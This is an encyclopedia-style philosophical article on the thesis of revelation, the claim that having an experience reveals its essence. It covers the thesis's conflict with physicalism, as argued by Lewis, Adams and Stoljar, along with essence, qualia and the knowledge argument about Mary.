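# Whether introspection reveals the physical nature of experiences

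## Experiences, physicalism and essences

In the philosophy of mind, revelation is the thesis that having an experience puts a person in a position to know what the experience essentially is. It matters chiefly because it appears to conflict with physicalism, the view that everything is physical or holds wholly because of what is physical. David Lewis's *Should a Materialist Believe in Qualia?* (1995) set out the conflict from the physicalist's side, and most later discussion starts from that short paper.

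Suppose that a woman has a headache, and that her pain is a firing of C-fibres, the nerve fibres that philosophers traditionally use as their example (the real physiology of pain is more complicated, but the debate does not depend on the details). She has never heard of C-fibres, but she knows that her head hurts, and she would probably add that nobody could know better than she does what the pain is. If she does know what it is, then it seems that she should know something about C-fibres. If she does not, then a person can attend to her pain as closely as she likes and still not know what it is. How serious either result would be depends on what "physical" means and on what counts as knowing "what something is", and philosophers use both expressions in several ways.

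### Phenomenal properties

Philosophers of mind use "experience" to mean a psychological event, typically one of perception or bodily sensation. Stoljar, in *Lewis on Materialism and Experience*, contrasts this with the broader ordinary usage, in which a royal wedding can be an experience. In the narrower sense, the experiences are events such as tasting the champagne at the wedding or feeling the ring in one's pocket. Each such event happens once, at a particular time, but experiences also fall into types. Two experiences belong to the same type when having one is like having the other.

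A phenomenal property is a property of an experience that makes up what it is like to have it, such as the felt dullness of an ache. The older term is "quale", plural "qualia". Block (1995), in *Qualia*, gives as examples how it feels to see, hear, smell and have a pain, and remarks that hardly anyone could deny that there are qualia in this modest sense. The controversy is over whether they can be characterised in other terms, for instance by what they cause people to do. Revelation concerns only phenomenal properties. The woman's headache has many other properties (it began at noon, it is her third this week, an aspirin would end it), and nobody thinks that she could discover all of them just by having it.

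Introspection is attending to one's own current experience and forming judgements about it on that basis. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Introspection*, also includes very recent mental states, and contrasts introspection with other ways people learn about their own minds, such as reading psychology books, looking at their faces in a mirror or examining a read-out of their brain activity. With a good enough scanner, the woman with the headache could find out that her C-fibres are firing, but she would be learning about her pain as a doctor might. The question is how much she can learn about it by introspection alone.

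Someone who thinks about her pain as *this* feeling uses a phenomenal concept, which picks out a phenomenal property by how the experience feels. Cortesi (2023), in *The Thesis of Revelation in the Philosophy of Mind*, discusses people with congenital analgesia, a very rare condition in which a person cannot feel physical pain. Such a person may learn a great deal about nerves, injuries and wincing, but he cannot learn from any description how pain feels. He has a concept of pain but lacks the phenomenal concept of it. Some philosophers state revelation in terms of these concepts, as the claim that anyone who has the phenomenal concept of pain can tell from it what pain essentially is.

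### Versions of physicalism

The simplest version of physicalism about the mind is the identity theory, whose modern form goes back to U. T. Place, Herbert Feigl and J. J. C. Smart in the 1950s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory*, these philosophers held that experiences are brain processes and do not merely accompany them. Place compared this to lightning. People can tell whether there is lightning by looking, but they needed theory and experiment to discover that it is a motion of electric charges. "Lightning" and "motion of electric charges" also differ in meaning, though they refer to the same thing. Lewis's first published paper, *An Argument for the Identity Theory* (1966), states the view as "every experience is identical with some physical state".

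That formulation leaves open a possibility that matters for revelation. Somebody could agree that the headache is a brain event but hold that this event also has a non-physical property, its painfulness. A thoroughgoing identity theorist has to rule this out by identifying the properties too, and say that for an experience to be painful just is for it to be a firing of C-fibres.

Many physicalists find this too narrow. Other animals presumably feel pain although their nervous systems differ a good deal from the human one, and if so, pain cannot be identical to a specifically human kind of neural activity. Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor pressed this objection, which led many philosophers to think in terms of realisation. On this approach, a state is pain because of its causal role, which is to be typically caused by bodily damage and to cause wincing and a wish that it would stop. Different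 physical states may play this role in humans and octopuses, and each realises pain. Melnyk generalises this idea into a formulation of physicalism on which every entity either belongs to physics in a narrow sense or is realised by something that does. Lewis also defined pain by its role, but he remained an identity theorist because he took "pain" to name whatever physical state plays that role. Liu, in *Phenomenal Experience and the Thesis of Revelation*, distinguishes Lewis's view, on which the essence of pain is physical, from that of functionalists who identify pain with the role itself and so take its essence to be functional.

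The weakest version of physicalism holds only that everything "supervenes on, or is necessitated by, the physical" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2015). One way to make this precise is to compare possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. Physicalism is then true of our world if any world physically exactly like it is exactly like it in every respect, pains included. As Stoljar explains, Lewis saw that this test is too strict. A world physically just like ours could surely also contain ghostly stuff that never affected anything, and a physicalist has no reason to deny that, since physicalism is a claim about how things actually are. Lewis therefore restricted the comparison to worlds without basic properties foreign to ours.

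Necessitation may not be enough for physicalism. Jackson, in *Physicalism and the A Priori*, points out that if God exists necessarily, then every physical state of the world necessitates God's existence, yet theists who believe this are not physicalists. Jackson prefers to define physicalism about the mind as the thesis that mental properties are identical with properties one can specify without using mental concepts. Philosophers sometimes apply the word "physical" only to properties of the kind basic physics posits, such as charge, and sometimes to anything that those properties realise or necessitate.

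Each of these versions of physicalism can take an a priori or an a posteriori form. Both forms hold that the physical facts fix the facts about experience, but they differ over whether one could in principle deduce the facts about experience from the physical ones. A priori physicalists, such as Lewis and Jackson, hold that one could. Jackson gives the example of an array of points, whose shape could be deduced by reasoning alone from the location of each point. A posteriori physicalists prefer the example of water. They hold that the distribution of H2O fixes where the water is, but that nobody could deduce facts about water from facts about H2O without the empirical discovery that water is H2O. Similarly, they think the physical facts settle that the woman is in pain, although nobody could deduce it from them.

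Jackson does not believe that this can be a disagreement about the nature of pain. If painfulness is a physical property, as both camps say, then some physical property necessitates it a priori, because every property necessitates itself a priori. The two camps can then disagree only about how people's words and concepts for experiences work, and a posteriori physicalists do rely mainly on phenomenal concepts. Both camps are concerned with an inference from the physical facts to the experience. The woman with the headache would have to infer the physical facts from her experience, and a priori physicalism does not imply that she can.

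### Essence

People can know a thing very well by everyday standards without knowing its essence. Stoljar (2006), in *The Argument from Revelation*, imagines having a diamond in his pocket. That alone teaches him nothing, since he may not know it is there. But suppose he does know, and can reliably pick out diamonds at the jeweller's and say where the biggest ones come from. Then he knows what diamonds are in the sense that usually matters to most people, but he may still not know their chemical composition, which is surely essential to them. Similarly, people drank water, sailed on it and argued over rights to it for thousands of years before anybody knew that it was H2O.

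If revelation is true, an itch differs from a diamond in that someone with an itch in his toe already knows, or is in a position to know, what an itch essentially is. He has only accidental facts left to learn. Stoljar's examples are whether the dean has a similar itch and whether the dean had it all through last Wednesday's faculty meeting.

So what is an essence? Lewis gave a modal definition, that is, one in terms of what is necessary and possible. The essence of a thing is a property that it necessarily has and that nothing else could have. In Stoljar's rendering:

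F is the essence of *a* just in case, necessarily, for every *x*, *x* is F if and only if *x* = *a*.

Both halves of the condition are needed. Containing hydrogen is necessary to water, but many other substances contain hydrogen. Being the liquid in the oceans may in fact be unique to water, but the oceans could have consisted of something else. Being H2O satisfies both halves. In the debate about revelation, *a* is itself a property, such as the painfulness of a headache, so its essence is, strictly speaking, a property of a property.

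The best-known objection to modal accounts of essence comes from Kit Fine's *Essence and Modality* (1992). Given standard assumptions about sets, if Socrates exists then he necessarily belongs to the set whose only member is Socrates, and nothing else could belong to it. Lewis's definition therefore seems to make membership of this set the essence of Socrates. But one can understand perfectly well what Socrates is without ever having thought about sets. Fine adds that necessity cannot capture the asymmetry between Socrates and the set. Having Socrates as its member is part of the set's nature, but belonging to the set is not part of his, even though each necessarily stands in this relation to the other.

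Necessary truths raise a similar problem. It is necessary that there are infinitely many prime numbers, so it is necessary that, if Socrates exists, there are infinitely many prime numbers. If whatever is necessary to a thing belongs to its essence, this fact about primes belongs to the essence of Socrates, and anyone who discovers the nature of one thing discovers the nature of everything. Fine intended this as a joke at the expense of metaphysicians, but it bears directly on revelation. Stoljar provisionally stated the thesis as the claim that a person with an experience is in a position to know every essential property of it (*Lewis On Revelation*, 2005). If every necessary property counts as essential, the woman with the headache would have to be in a position to know all of mathematics, and the thesis would be hopeless for reasons unrelated to pain.

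Fine's alternative, which he traces to Aristotle, models essence on definition. Just as one can define a word by saying what it means, one can define a thing by saying what it is, for example a set by its members or a water molecule by its atoms. Liu adopts this account for revelation. In Liu's example, a person knows exactly what being triangular is if she knows that it is having a three-sided closed shape. Revelation would give her equally informative knowledge about painfulness, even if she could not put it into words. Stoljar keeps Lewis's definition and sets aside Fine's objections.

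The choice between a modal account of essence and Fine's makes little difference to the identity theory, because if being painful simply is being a firing of C-fibres, that will be its essence on either account. The choice matters more if pain and the firing of C-fibres are distinct but neither can occur without the other. On a modal account, occurring with the firing of C-fibres is then an essential property of pain. On Fine's account, it may not be part of what pain is, just as belonging to a set is not part of what Socrates is.

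### Where the name came from

The idea is much older than its name. Liu finds versions of it in Descartes, who thought that careful reflection could give people clear and distinct ideas of their sensations, and in Hume, who held that sensations and passions "appear, all of them, in their true colours". In 1912 Bertrand Russell wrote of a shade of colour in front of him, "I know the colour perfectly and completely when I see it". In 1989 Galen Strawson held that colour words, by their meaning, stand for properties that sensory experience can fully reveal.

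Mark Johnston (1992), in *How to Speak of the Colors*, named this last idea "Revelation". It holds, for example, that an ordinary visual experience of a canary-yellow thing fully reveals the intrinsic nature of canary yellow. Johnston lists it among five beliefs that are arguably central to how people think about colours. Another is Explanation, the belief that a thing's being canary yellow sometimes causes people to see it as canary yellow. He argues that these two cannot both be true. As far as science can tell, the experience is caused by the surface's microscopic structure, its disposition to reflect light in certain ways, or its disposition to look yellow to people. Looking at a canary does not reveal the nature of its microscopic structure or its reflectance. It may well reveal the nature of a disposition to look yellow, if the viewer takes the experience to be the effect of such a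 disposition. But the steady colours of things do not look like dispositions, because they do not shift as the observer moves, as highlights and the swirling colours on the back of a compact disc do. Johnston does not conclude that canaries are not yellow, because he thinks that properties satisfying the other four beliefs could still deserve the names of the colours.

Revelation can be a thesis about colours, such as the yellow of a canary's feathers, or about the experiences of a person looking at them. One can accept either thesis and reject the other. On Liu's and Johnston's readings, Descartes accepted revelation about experiences but rejected it about colours. He thought that people can come to know the nature of their own sensations, but he denied that visual sensations resemble the properties in objects that cause them, and compared these sensations to what a blind man feels through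 his cane. In 1995 Lewis called the thesis about experiences the Identification Thesis, but later writers have mostly used Johnston's term, "revelation".

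## Lewis's argument that we do not identify our experiences

Lewis formulated the Identification Thesis in a debate about the existence of God. Robert Adams had argued that only God could plausibly explain why sugar tastes the way it does, and Lewis replied on behalf of materialists, his word for physicalists. His paper and Adams's answer appeared together in *Christian Philosophy and the Mind-Body Problem*, a 1995 issue of the journal *Faith and Philosophy*.

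### Why sugar tastes sweet

In *Flavors, Colors, and God*, Adams (1987) asks why ripe tomatoes do not look the way lemons look, and why sugar does not taste like salt. The obvious answer is physiological. Sugar affects receptors on the tongue, which send signals to the brain, the brain goes into a certain state, and the person tastes something sweet. Adams accepts this but thinks it leaves his question unanswered, because it does not explain why that brain state goes with that taste. A pattern of electrical activity seems no better suited to a sweet taste than to a salty one, or to no taste at all.

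Medieval Aristotelians answered that the redness of an apple spreads through the air and the eye until it reaches the mind, so the quality in the experience resembles the quality in the apple. Galileo and other founders of modern science gave up this theory, partly because they wanted a mathematical physics and such qualities were hard to measure. Descartes and Locke then attributed the connection between brain states and sensations to God's will, and Adams thinks nobody has since proposed anything more promising.

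Could a law of nature explain the connection instead? Adams considers what the law would have to look like. One function, F, would assign a number to each physical state *p*, and another function, S, would assign a number to each quale *q*. The law would then be:

If F(*p*) = S(*q*), then *p* causes *q*.

This explains something only if S orders the qualia by how they feel. If scientists had to look up which brain state goes with a quale before they could give it a number, the law would merely restate the correlations. Musical pitches have an order of the right kind, and perhaps hues do too. But the law would have to cover all the senses at once, and Adams does not believe there is a natural scale on which, say, the taste of anise comes between blue and the smell of hydrogen sulphide. He concludes that theism has an advantage here, though he offers this as part of a cumulative case for God,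 not as a proof.

A materialist can reply that if the taste of sugar is a brain state, nobody needs to explain why the two go together. Adams foresaw this reply and points out that identifying the mind with the brain is not enough, because one could still ask why a brain with these electrical properties also has those qualia. Even if the materialist identifies the qualia with those properties too, one can ask why this property seems to its owner as it does. To stop the questions, the materialist would have to eliminate qualia or reduce them to physical properties in a very extreme way, and Adams thinks that anyone can refute such a view by "seeing red and yellow and tasting onions".

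In his paper, Lewis tries to show that materialism is much less desperate than this. He answers the question in its title, whether a materialist should believe in qualia, with "Yes and no".

### The role of qualia

Lewis treats "qualia" as a name for whatever occupies a certain role. He thinks everyone tacitly knows this role because it is part of folk psychology, the everyday theory people use to explain and predict behaviour. Suppose, to use Liu's example, that somebody tastes Vegemite for the first time. According to folk psychology, the quale of her experience enables her to recognise the taste later and to imagine it. It causes her pleasure or disgust, and it leads her to judge that Vegemite tastes much like Marmite, just as the qualia of colour experiences lead people to judge that two colours nearly match or contrast strikingly. She also identifies the quale, that is, she knows exactly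 what it is.

A materialist can easily accept most of this, since a brain state could cause abilities, disgust and judgements of similarity. Only identification makes trouble. Lewis cannot treat it as an isolated extra, however, because he thinks that in folk psychology it explains the abilities. According to the folk theory, as he reconstructs it, the woman will recognise Vegemite next week because she learned today exactly what its taste is. (Stoljar doubts that folk psychology contains any such claim.)

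### What identification requires

Lewis has in mind "an uncommonly demanding and literal sense of 'knowing what'", stronger than the ordinary sense in which people know what water is without knowing any chemistry. In the passages that Liu examines, Lewis explains this sense in two ways. First, when somebody has an experience with quale Q, the knowledge she gains by having it leaves open only those possibilities in which Q itself, rather than some other property, is the quale of her experience. Second, her knowledge "reveals the essence of Q", a property that Q must have and that nothing else could have.

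Lewis calls these formulations equivalent. If she knows that the quale of her experience has a certain property, and only Q could have that property, then she can rule out every possibility in which something other than Q is the quale. Conversely, if she can rule out all of those possibilities, she knows that the quale is Q, and being Q is a property that only Q could have. But the equivalence depends on Lewis's modal definition of essence. On Fine's account, she might be able to rule out every alternative to Q using a necessary and unique property that is not part of what Q is.

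Adams had already built a similar idea into his definition of "phenomenal qualia", a term he introduced for qualities "whose identity is completely determined by subjective experience". He thinks anyone who says that the identity of qualia depends on physical processes has changed the subject.

Here is a small example. Suppose that the woman with the headache has never been in pain before, and that there are three candidates for the quale of pain:

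- being a firing of C-fibres
- being a firing of some other nerve fibres, which we can call D-fibres
- some non-physical property.

Before the headache, she has no idea which of these it is. If the Identification Thesis is true, the headache tells her. If the quale is in fact the firing of C-fibres, she can now rule out both the D-fibres and the non-physical property. Lewis thinks that all three candidates are still open. She has learned to recognise pain and found out that she dislikes it, but the same would have happened if one of the other properties had occupied the role.

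The thesis is neutral between the three. If the quale were the non-physical property, she could rule out both kinds of fibre, and having a headache would be enough to refute the identity theory.

In all three possibilities she is in pain, and Lewis does not deny that she can know this. Stoljar uses the name "self-presentation" for the principle that having an experience puts people in a position to know that they are having it. This principle is much weaker than the Identification Thesis, because knowing that one is having an experience does not require knowing its nature, just as a man can know that there is a diamond in his pocket without knowing what diamonds are made of.

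Robert Stalnaker and Wolfgang Schwarz have argued that Lewis is not entitled to leave all three possibilities open. In 1996 Lewis proposed that a person's evidence eliminates a possibility unless her perceptual experience and memory in that possibility exactly match her actual experience and memory. If her pain is a firing of C-fibres, then a possibility in which her D-fibres fire instead seems to contain a different experience, so her evidence eliminates it. She would then know that her C-fibres are firing, and Lewis's theory of knowledge would commit him to the thesis he rejects. Stoljar replies on Lewis's behalf that two experiences can match by having the same role or by having the same essence. If having the same role is enough, her evidence eliminates neither the possibility involving D-fibres nor the one involving a non-physical property.

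This reply suits Lewis, who already defines experiences by their roles, and Stoljar sees no reason why the theory of knowledge should work less well on this reading. But a believer in the Identification Thesis will probably object, because she thinks that her evidence includes how the pain feels and does not think that this feel is just a matter of the pain's causes and effects.

### Four claims that cannot all be true

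Stoljar sets out the conflict with materialism as four claims about a man called Fred, where E is an experience, such as a pain, and P is a physical state:

1. If Fred has E, he knows the essence of E, or is in a position to know it.
2. Fred has E.
3. It is at least part of the essence of E that E is P.
4. Fred neither knows nor is in a position to know that E is P.

If Fred has E, and having E puts him in a position to know its essence, then he is in a position to know that E is P. But he is not, so at least one of the claims is false.

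We can safely stipulate that Fred has E. It also seems safe to assume that he is ignorant, since plenty of people are in pain and know nothing about nerves. However, "in a position to know" is ambiguous. Fred might well be in a position to know that E is P in the sense that he could enrol in medical school, but that is clearly not the relevant sense for the Identification Thesis. Liu specifies that the knowledge must come from undergoing the experience alone, provided that the person is not distracted and can attend to it. If we read the phrase the same way when we describe Fred's ignorance, it is still very plausible that he is ignorant, and the inconsistency remains.

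In one sense, Fred also knows about P. Somebody who knows no chemistry still knows of H2O that it comes out of the tap, because he knows this of water, and water is H2O. Philosophers call this *de re* knowledge, which is knowledge about an object, however one thinks of it. Similarly, Fred knows of P that he is in it. But he lacks *de dicto* knowledge, which is knowledge that a statement is true, here that E is P. Liu and Stoljar both take the Identification Thesis to be about *de dicto* knowledge, so Fred's *de re* knowledge is not enough.

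The claim that E is a physical state needs more support, and Lewis had argued for it since 1966. In *An Argument for the Identity Theory* he discusses combination locks for bicycle chains. A causal role defines the state of being unlocked. Setting the combination typically causes this state, and a lock in this state typically opens when someone gently pulls it. Someone who examines such a lock may find slotted discs inside, and discover that setting the combination aligns the slots and that the lock opens when they are aligned. The alignment of the slots therefore has the role that defines being unlocked, so it must be the state of being unlocked.

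Lewis argues about experiences in the same way. Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, reduces the argument to a few lines, which for pain would be:

Pain is, by the meaning of the word, whatever state occupies causal role R. We know from physiology that the firing of C-fibres occupies that role. Therefore, pain is the firing of C-fibres.

Lewis thinks that scientists will have no choice but to identify pain with a neural state, whereas other identity theorists had said that they would do so because it makes for a simpler theory. He imagines a detective who announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body, and tells a long story about what each of them did. The audience then learns that Plum, Peacock and Mustard did all of these things, and that no other three people did. It would be odd for the audience to adopt the hypothesis that X is Plum for the sake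 of simplicity, since it already follows from what they know.

Lewis thinks that something physical occupies the role of pain because, as far as science can tell, physical events never need a non-physical explanation. Part of pain's role is to make people wince, and wincing is a physical event. Non-physical states that affect nothing physical might also accompany brain states, but by Lewis's definition they could not be pains.

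This argument also helps to explain how E can be physical without Fred's knowing it. According to *An Argument for the Identity Theory*, the neural state has its causal role only accidentally, because of the laws of nature. A person who thinks of pain as the state with that role therefore knows something true and useful about it, but not what it essentially is. Similarly, most cyclists know whether their locks are unlocked without knowing about the slotted discs.

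Functionalists who identify pain with the causal role itself do not accept that E is identical to P. If the role can be described in everyday words, without neuroscience, then perhaps Fred could learn it just by being in pain, and the conflict would disappear. Liu argues that he could not. A full description of the role includes the fact that bodily damage causes pain, but a headache does not reveal anything about bodily damage, and even a pain in a cut finger does not on its own reveal the cut. A narrower description could include only what a person could plausibly learn from being in pain, for instance that it makes him wince and want it to stop. But this would not distinguish pain from the experience of biting into a lemon or hearing a loud fire alarm, which can have the same effects.

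The same is true of colours. One has to mention some red things, such as British pillar boxes, to distinguish the role of experiences of red from that of experiences of green, and nobody learns about pillar boxes merely by having an experience of red. Liu's argument seems right about the roles that functionalists have described so far. They could still find a description that only pain satisfies and that people could learn from pain alone, but it is hard to think of one.

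### Discoveries in neurophysiology

Since Fred's pain and his ignorance are both hard to deny, we must give up either the Identification Thesis or the claim that E is essentially physical. Lewis gives up the thesis. He reasons that if the quale of pain is essentially the property of being a firing of C-fibres, then anyone who identified it would come to know, by introspection alone, that C-fibres were firing in her. "Making discoveries in neurophysiology is not so easy!" Lewis wrote, and he concluded that, if materialism is true, people "seldom, if ever" identify the qualia of their experiences.

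A neurophysiologist with a headache may know that it is a firing of C-fibres. But she learned this from laboratory research, her own or someone else's. The thesis is about what she can learn by having the headache, and in that respect she is no better off than Fred.

### Why qualia seem simple

The taste of sugar does not seem to have parts, whereas any brain state that might be identical to it presumably involves a great many cells. Adams reports that the materialist D. M. Armstrong thought laws connecting "incredible physiological complexities" with relatively simple mental events would fit very badly with the rest of science.

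Lewis derives the simplicity of qualia from the Identification Thesis. He assumes that a property with a structure has that structure essentially. So if people know exactly what their qualia are, the qualia cannot have any hidden structure, or "grain". People notice no structure in their qualia, so qualia are simple.

Liu restricts the conclusion to some qualia, such as those of seeing red or hearing middle C, because a complicated visual experience does seem to have structure. Even an experience of a single colour may have some. Adams mentions experimental evidence for the view that the quale of orange is composed of those of red and yellow, though he thinks that those two are simple. The premise that the argument needs also depends on how the thesis is formulated. If having an experience only puts people in a position to know its essence, they might overlook a structure that they could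 have noticed. Liu therefore needs the stronger premise that in some cases people are not even in a position to know of any structure. Lewis needs only the premise that they do not notice any, because he formulates the thesis in terms of knowledge that they actually gain.

If the argument worked, a dualist could use it as another objection to materialism, arguing that the firing of C-fibres has a structure and painfulness has none, so they are different properties. But this objection depends on the Identification Thesis. Without that thesis, there is no reason to think that people would notice any structure painfulness has, just as they don't notice the structure of water by drinking it.

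Lewis's argument bears on Adams's objection to Leibniz, who thought that tastes and colours are confused perceptions of the shapes and motions of minute particles. On Leibniz's theory, tastes and colours have a hidden complexity that would explain their connection with the physical world. Adams considers it fatal to this theory that people can simply see and taste that red and sweet have no such structure. If Lewis is right, people cannot see or taste that the structure is absent. They can only fail to notice it, which is what one would expect whether or not it is there.

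### The dualist's use of the same claims

A dualist can start from the same four claims and reach the opposite conclusion. She agrees that Fred is in pain and knows no neurophysiology, keeps the Identification Thesis, and infers that his pain is not a physical state. The inconsistency alone does not favour Lewis's conclusion over hers. Lewis's conclusion in 1995 is that a *materialist* cannot accept the thesis, and Adams can agree with this. Lewis would have begged the question if he had tried to convince Adams that the thesis is false merely by pointing out that materialism rules it out.

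To go further, Lewis needs a reason for materialism that does not already assume that the Identification Thesis is false. His causal argument seems to provide one. *An Argument for the Identity Theory* presents the definition of experiences by their causal roles as neutral about what experiences are, so they could still turn out to be neural states, "pulsations of ectoplasm" or just experiences and nothing else. Lewis's confidence in physics comes from the success of science, not from introspection. A dualist who keeps the Identification Thesis therefore has to reject at least one of these premises. She can hold that physics leaves out some causes of people's movements, or that something other than its causal role makes a state a pain. Neither view is absurd, but she has to defend one of them, and Fred's ignorance of neurophysiology does not help her do that.

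The dualist's argument may also prove more than she wants. Stoljar imagines a spiritualist who identifies having a certain experience with being a thought in the mind of God. A member of an atheist cult could have the experience without knowing this, so the same reasoning would refute the spiritualist, as well as anyone who identified experiences with arrangements of pumpkins. According to Stoljar, a person who accepts the argument has to treat experiences as primitive, wholly distinct from everything else in the world. Some dualists are happy to do so. Adams might be one of them, since he appeals to God to explain why qualia go with brain states and does not identify qualia with anything in God's mind.

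In his reply *Qualia*, Adams (1995) traces the disagreement to Lewis's definition of experiences by their causal roles. He thinks Lewis already implicitly rejected the Identification Thesis by adopting this definition in 1966, and describes his own acceptance of the thesis as a rejection of the definition. He believes that introspection gives him knowledge that Lewis's materialism leaves out, but concedes that "argument on this subject is difficult".

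If Adams is right, the definition is not as neutral as Lewis supposed. By 1995 Lewis had also come to think that identification is part of the role of qualia, which raised a further difficulty. If a quale has to occupy the whole role, no neural property can be a quale, since having an experience with a neural property does not tell people what that property is. The causal argument would then fail at the premise about physiology. It succeeds only if a quale need only occupy most of the role.

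Lewis had allowed for such cases in 1972. If the detective says that Y went up to the attic at 11:17 when the time was actually 11:37, his story is false, but "X", "Y" and "Z" still name the people of whom the rest is true. A materialist can try to treat identification as a similarly small mistake in folk psychology's story, but Adams considers it the most important thing in that story. Lewis did not think that the meaning of "qualia" settles how much of the role a property must occupy to deserve the name, and he suggested that the question may be partly political.

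## What experience still teaches us on Lewis's view

If no physical property occupies the whole role of qualia, a materialist could conclude that there are no qualia. Lewis prefers to say that qualia exist but "are not quite as we take them to be". He describes physical properties as imperfect deservers of the name because they do most of what folk psychology says qualia do, which he thinks is good enough. People made a similar decision about atoms. "Atom" originally meant something indivisible, but when physicists split the atom, nobody concluded that atoms had never existed.

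Stoljar collects eight principles about experience from Lewis's writings, and Lewis gives up only one of them, the Identification Thesis. On Lewis's view, an experience still has its causal role, gives people abilities, carries information, and disposes the person to believe that information. There is still something it is like to have the experience, and the person knows what it is like and knows that she is having it. Lewis admits that it would not be altogether wrong to call him an eliminativist, but he is an eliminativist about only one part of the role. Whether that part is small depends on what people can still know about their experiences without it.

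### Fred the burglar

People know many things about objects they cannot identify. Lewis's example is a burglar called Fred (not the Fred who knows no neurophysiology). A householder hears somebody climbing through the kitchen window and knows *de dicto* that the person in the kitchen is a burglar. That person is Fred, so the householder also knows *de re*, of Fred, that he is a burglar. But the householder does not know who is in the kitchen, and could not send the police to Fred's house.

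In the passage Stoljar quotes, Lewis explains *de re* knowledge as a combination of what he calls narrow knowledge and a fact about the world. The householder's narrow knowledge is what he knows from his own point of view, roughly "the person I am hearing is a burglar". Narrow knowledge includes knowledge *de se*, which is knowledge about oneself as oneself. The fact about the world is who that person is. If Fred's brother had climbed in instead and made the same noises, the householder's narrow knowledge would have been the same, but he would have known of the brother, not of Fred, that he was a burglar.

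The woman with the headache is in a similar position. She is acquainted with a property and knows that it is among the qualia of her experience. If the property is being a firing of C-fibres, then she knows *of that physical property* that it is among her qualia. If her D-fibres had been firing instead and had played the same role, she would have known this of a different property without noticing any difference.

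Lewis even concedes that this *de re* knowledge identifies her quale "in the strongest sense", since it concerns that property and no other. This concession does little to weaken his view, because he still denies that her narrow knowledge identifies the quale, and she would need narrow knowledge to work out from her headache which nerve fibres were firing.

### Mary and the ability hypothesis

When people say that they know what pain is like, they mean something more than *de re* knowledge of a brain property. Jackson's 1982 knowledge argument against materialism is about this further knowledge. Mary is a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. From books and a black-and-white television, she learns all the physical facts about colour vision, including which wavelengths stimulate the retina and what happens in the brain as a result. One day she leaves the room and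 sees something red. It seems obvious that she learns what it is like to see red. But she already knew all the physical facts, so it seems that there are other facts as well.

A posteriori physicalists can reply that what Mary learns follows from the physical facts, though reasoning alone could not show that it does. Lewis cannot say this, because he is an a priori physicalist. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* lists nine controversial assumptions behind the argument, and Lewis attacks the one that Mary's new knowledge is a kind of information. In *What Experience Teaches* (1988), he holds that knowing what an experience is like means being able to remember, imagine and recognise it. He adopted this view, called the ability hypothesis, from Laurence Nemirow.

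Lewis (1983) uses the example of Vegemite in *Philosophical Papers*. He thinks materialists should admit that no lesson in chemistry or physiology will teach people what it tastes like. On his view, tasting it gives people abilities that nobody should expect lessons to provide, such as the ability to predict whether they would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. He does not think that tasting it also rules out any possibilities that they had left open.

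Lewis illustrates this with an imaginary machine that can store and reason with any information people give it. When someone shows it a pattern, it also makes a template that lets it recognise the pattern later. If its owners give it a complete description of a pattern it has never scanned, it can answer any question about the pattern but cannot recognise it, because it has no template. When they show it the pattern, it gains an ability but no information. Lewis says only that people "might be rather like that". The example shows that new abilities need not bring new information, even when the machine can get them only by exposure. It does not show that Mary gains only abilities.

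Philosophers often object that Mary must learn some fact, if only the fact that *this* is what it is like to see red. Schwarz, in *What the Ability Hypothesis Is Not*, replies that Lewis never denied this. By "information" Lewis meant knowledge that rules out possible worlds. He agreed that Mary learns that she is now seeing colours, which she could not have known before because it was not true. He also found it plausible that she acquires new concepts that let her think about old facts in a new way. But he doubted that new concepts explain her progress, because people presumably acquire new concepts by learning Russian too, and nobody thinks there are facts that only Russian speakers can know. According to Schwarz, refuting Lewis requires showing either that knowing what an experience is like does not consist in the abilities Lewis describes, or that gaining those abilities involves ruling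 out possible worlds.

If Mary gains no information of the relevant kind, it is still odd that so many people think she does. In 1988 Lewis blamed a "gratuitous metaphysical gloss" that philosophers put on the story. Stoljar finds this unconvincing, since the story impresses people who hold no particular metaphysical theory. He thinks Lewis had a better explanation available by 1995. If folk psychology includes the Identification Thesis, people will naturally assume that Mary acquires her new abilities by finding out the essence of the experience. A materialist can reject that assumption and still accept that she acquires the abilities. But this explanation depends on Lewis's claim about folk psychology, which Stoljar himself doubts.

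Stoljar also thinks the ability hypothesis addresses the wrong feature of the story, namely that Mary's experience is new to her. The hypothesis explains what people gain from new experiences, but he holds that there are equally persuasive examples in which nobody has a new experience, and the hypothesis does not apply to these.

### Adams on seeing a painting

Adams reads Lewis's paper as an attempt to show how little a materialist has to eliminate, and answers that this is "much too much". The Identification Thesis looks like a claim about how people know their qualia, so Lewis might ask why losing it matters if people still have other ways of knowing. Adams replies that the loss also affects *what* people know.

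His example is a visit to Warner Sallman's *Head of Christ*, a painting he had seen only in reproductions. He did not much care for it and did not expect to enjoy it, though he did. He went mainly because he was curious about what it looked like, and he thinks this included wanting to know what the experience of seeing it was like.

Adams considers the kinds of knowledge that Lewis can offer him. He could describe the painting and his experience, but he thinks he can do so only because he already has a richer knowledge of the experience. He may know *de re* of certain physical properties that they are his qualia, but he was not curious about that. He no doubt acquired abilities to recognise and imagine the experience, but these were not what he chiefly wanted either. He wanted what he calls contemplative knowledge, which he had while he was looking at the painting and which he believes includes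 a very large part of what makes life worth living.

Adams seems to be right that he did not go to see the painting for the sake of the abilities. Someone who knew he would completely forget the painting as soon as he left the room might still want to see it. But a materialist can accept that this person wants the experience and has it. Adams needs the further claim that having the experience amounts to knowing what its qualities are, in a sense that is incompatible with physicalism. He supports this by introspection, saying that he observes his knowledge at least as directly and surely as he observes the words on the page in front of him. Lewis would presumably accept that Adams observes something, but they disagree about whether Adams thereby knows its essence, and the visit to the painting does not settle that disagreement.

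### Know-how and knowledge of facts

Other critics have attacked the distinction between knowing how and knowing that. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argue that knowing how to swim is knowing a fact, roughly that a certain way of moving is a way to swim. If so, knowing how to imagine red is also knowing a proposition, *p*. Stoljar explains why this threatens Lewis whether or not Mary already knows *p* in her room.

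Suppose Mary already has the relevant know-how before she leaves the room. She may still gain an ability when she leaves, because people can know how to do things that they are unable to do. For example, a pianist who has just lost her arms in a car crash still knows how to play the piano. But Mary would gain no new know-how, so Lewis could no longer use know-how to explain why she seems to learn something.

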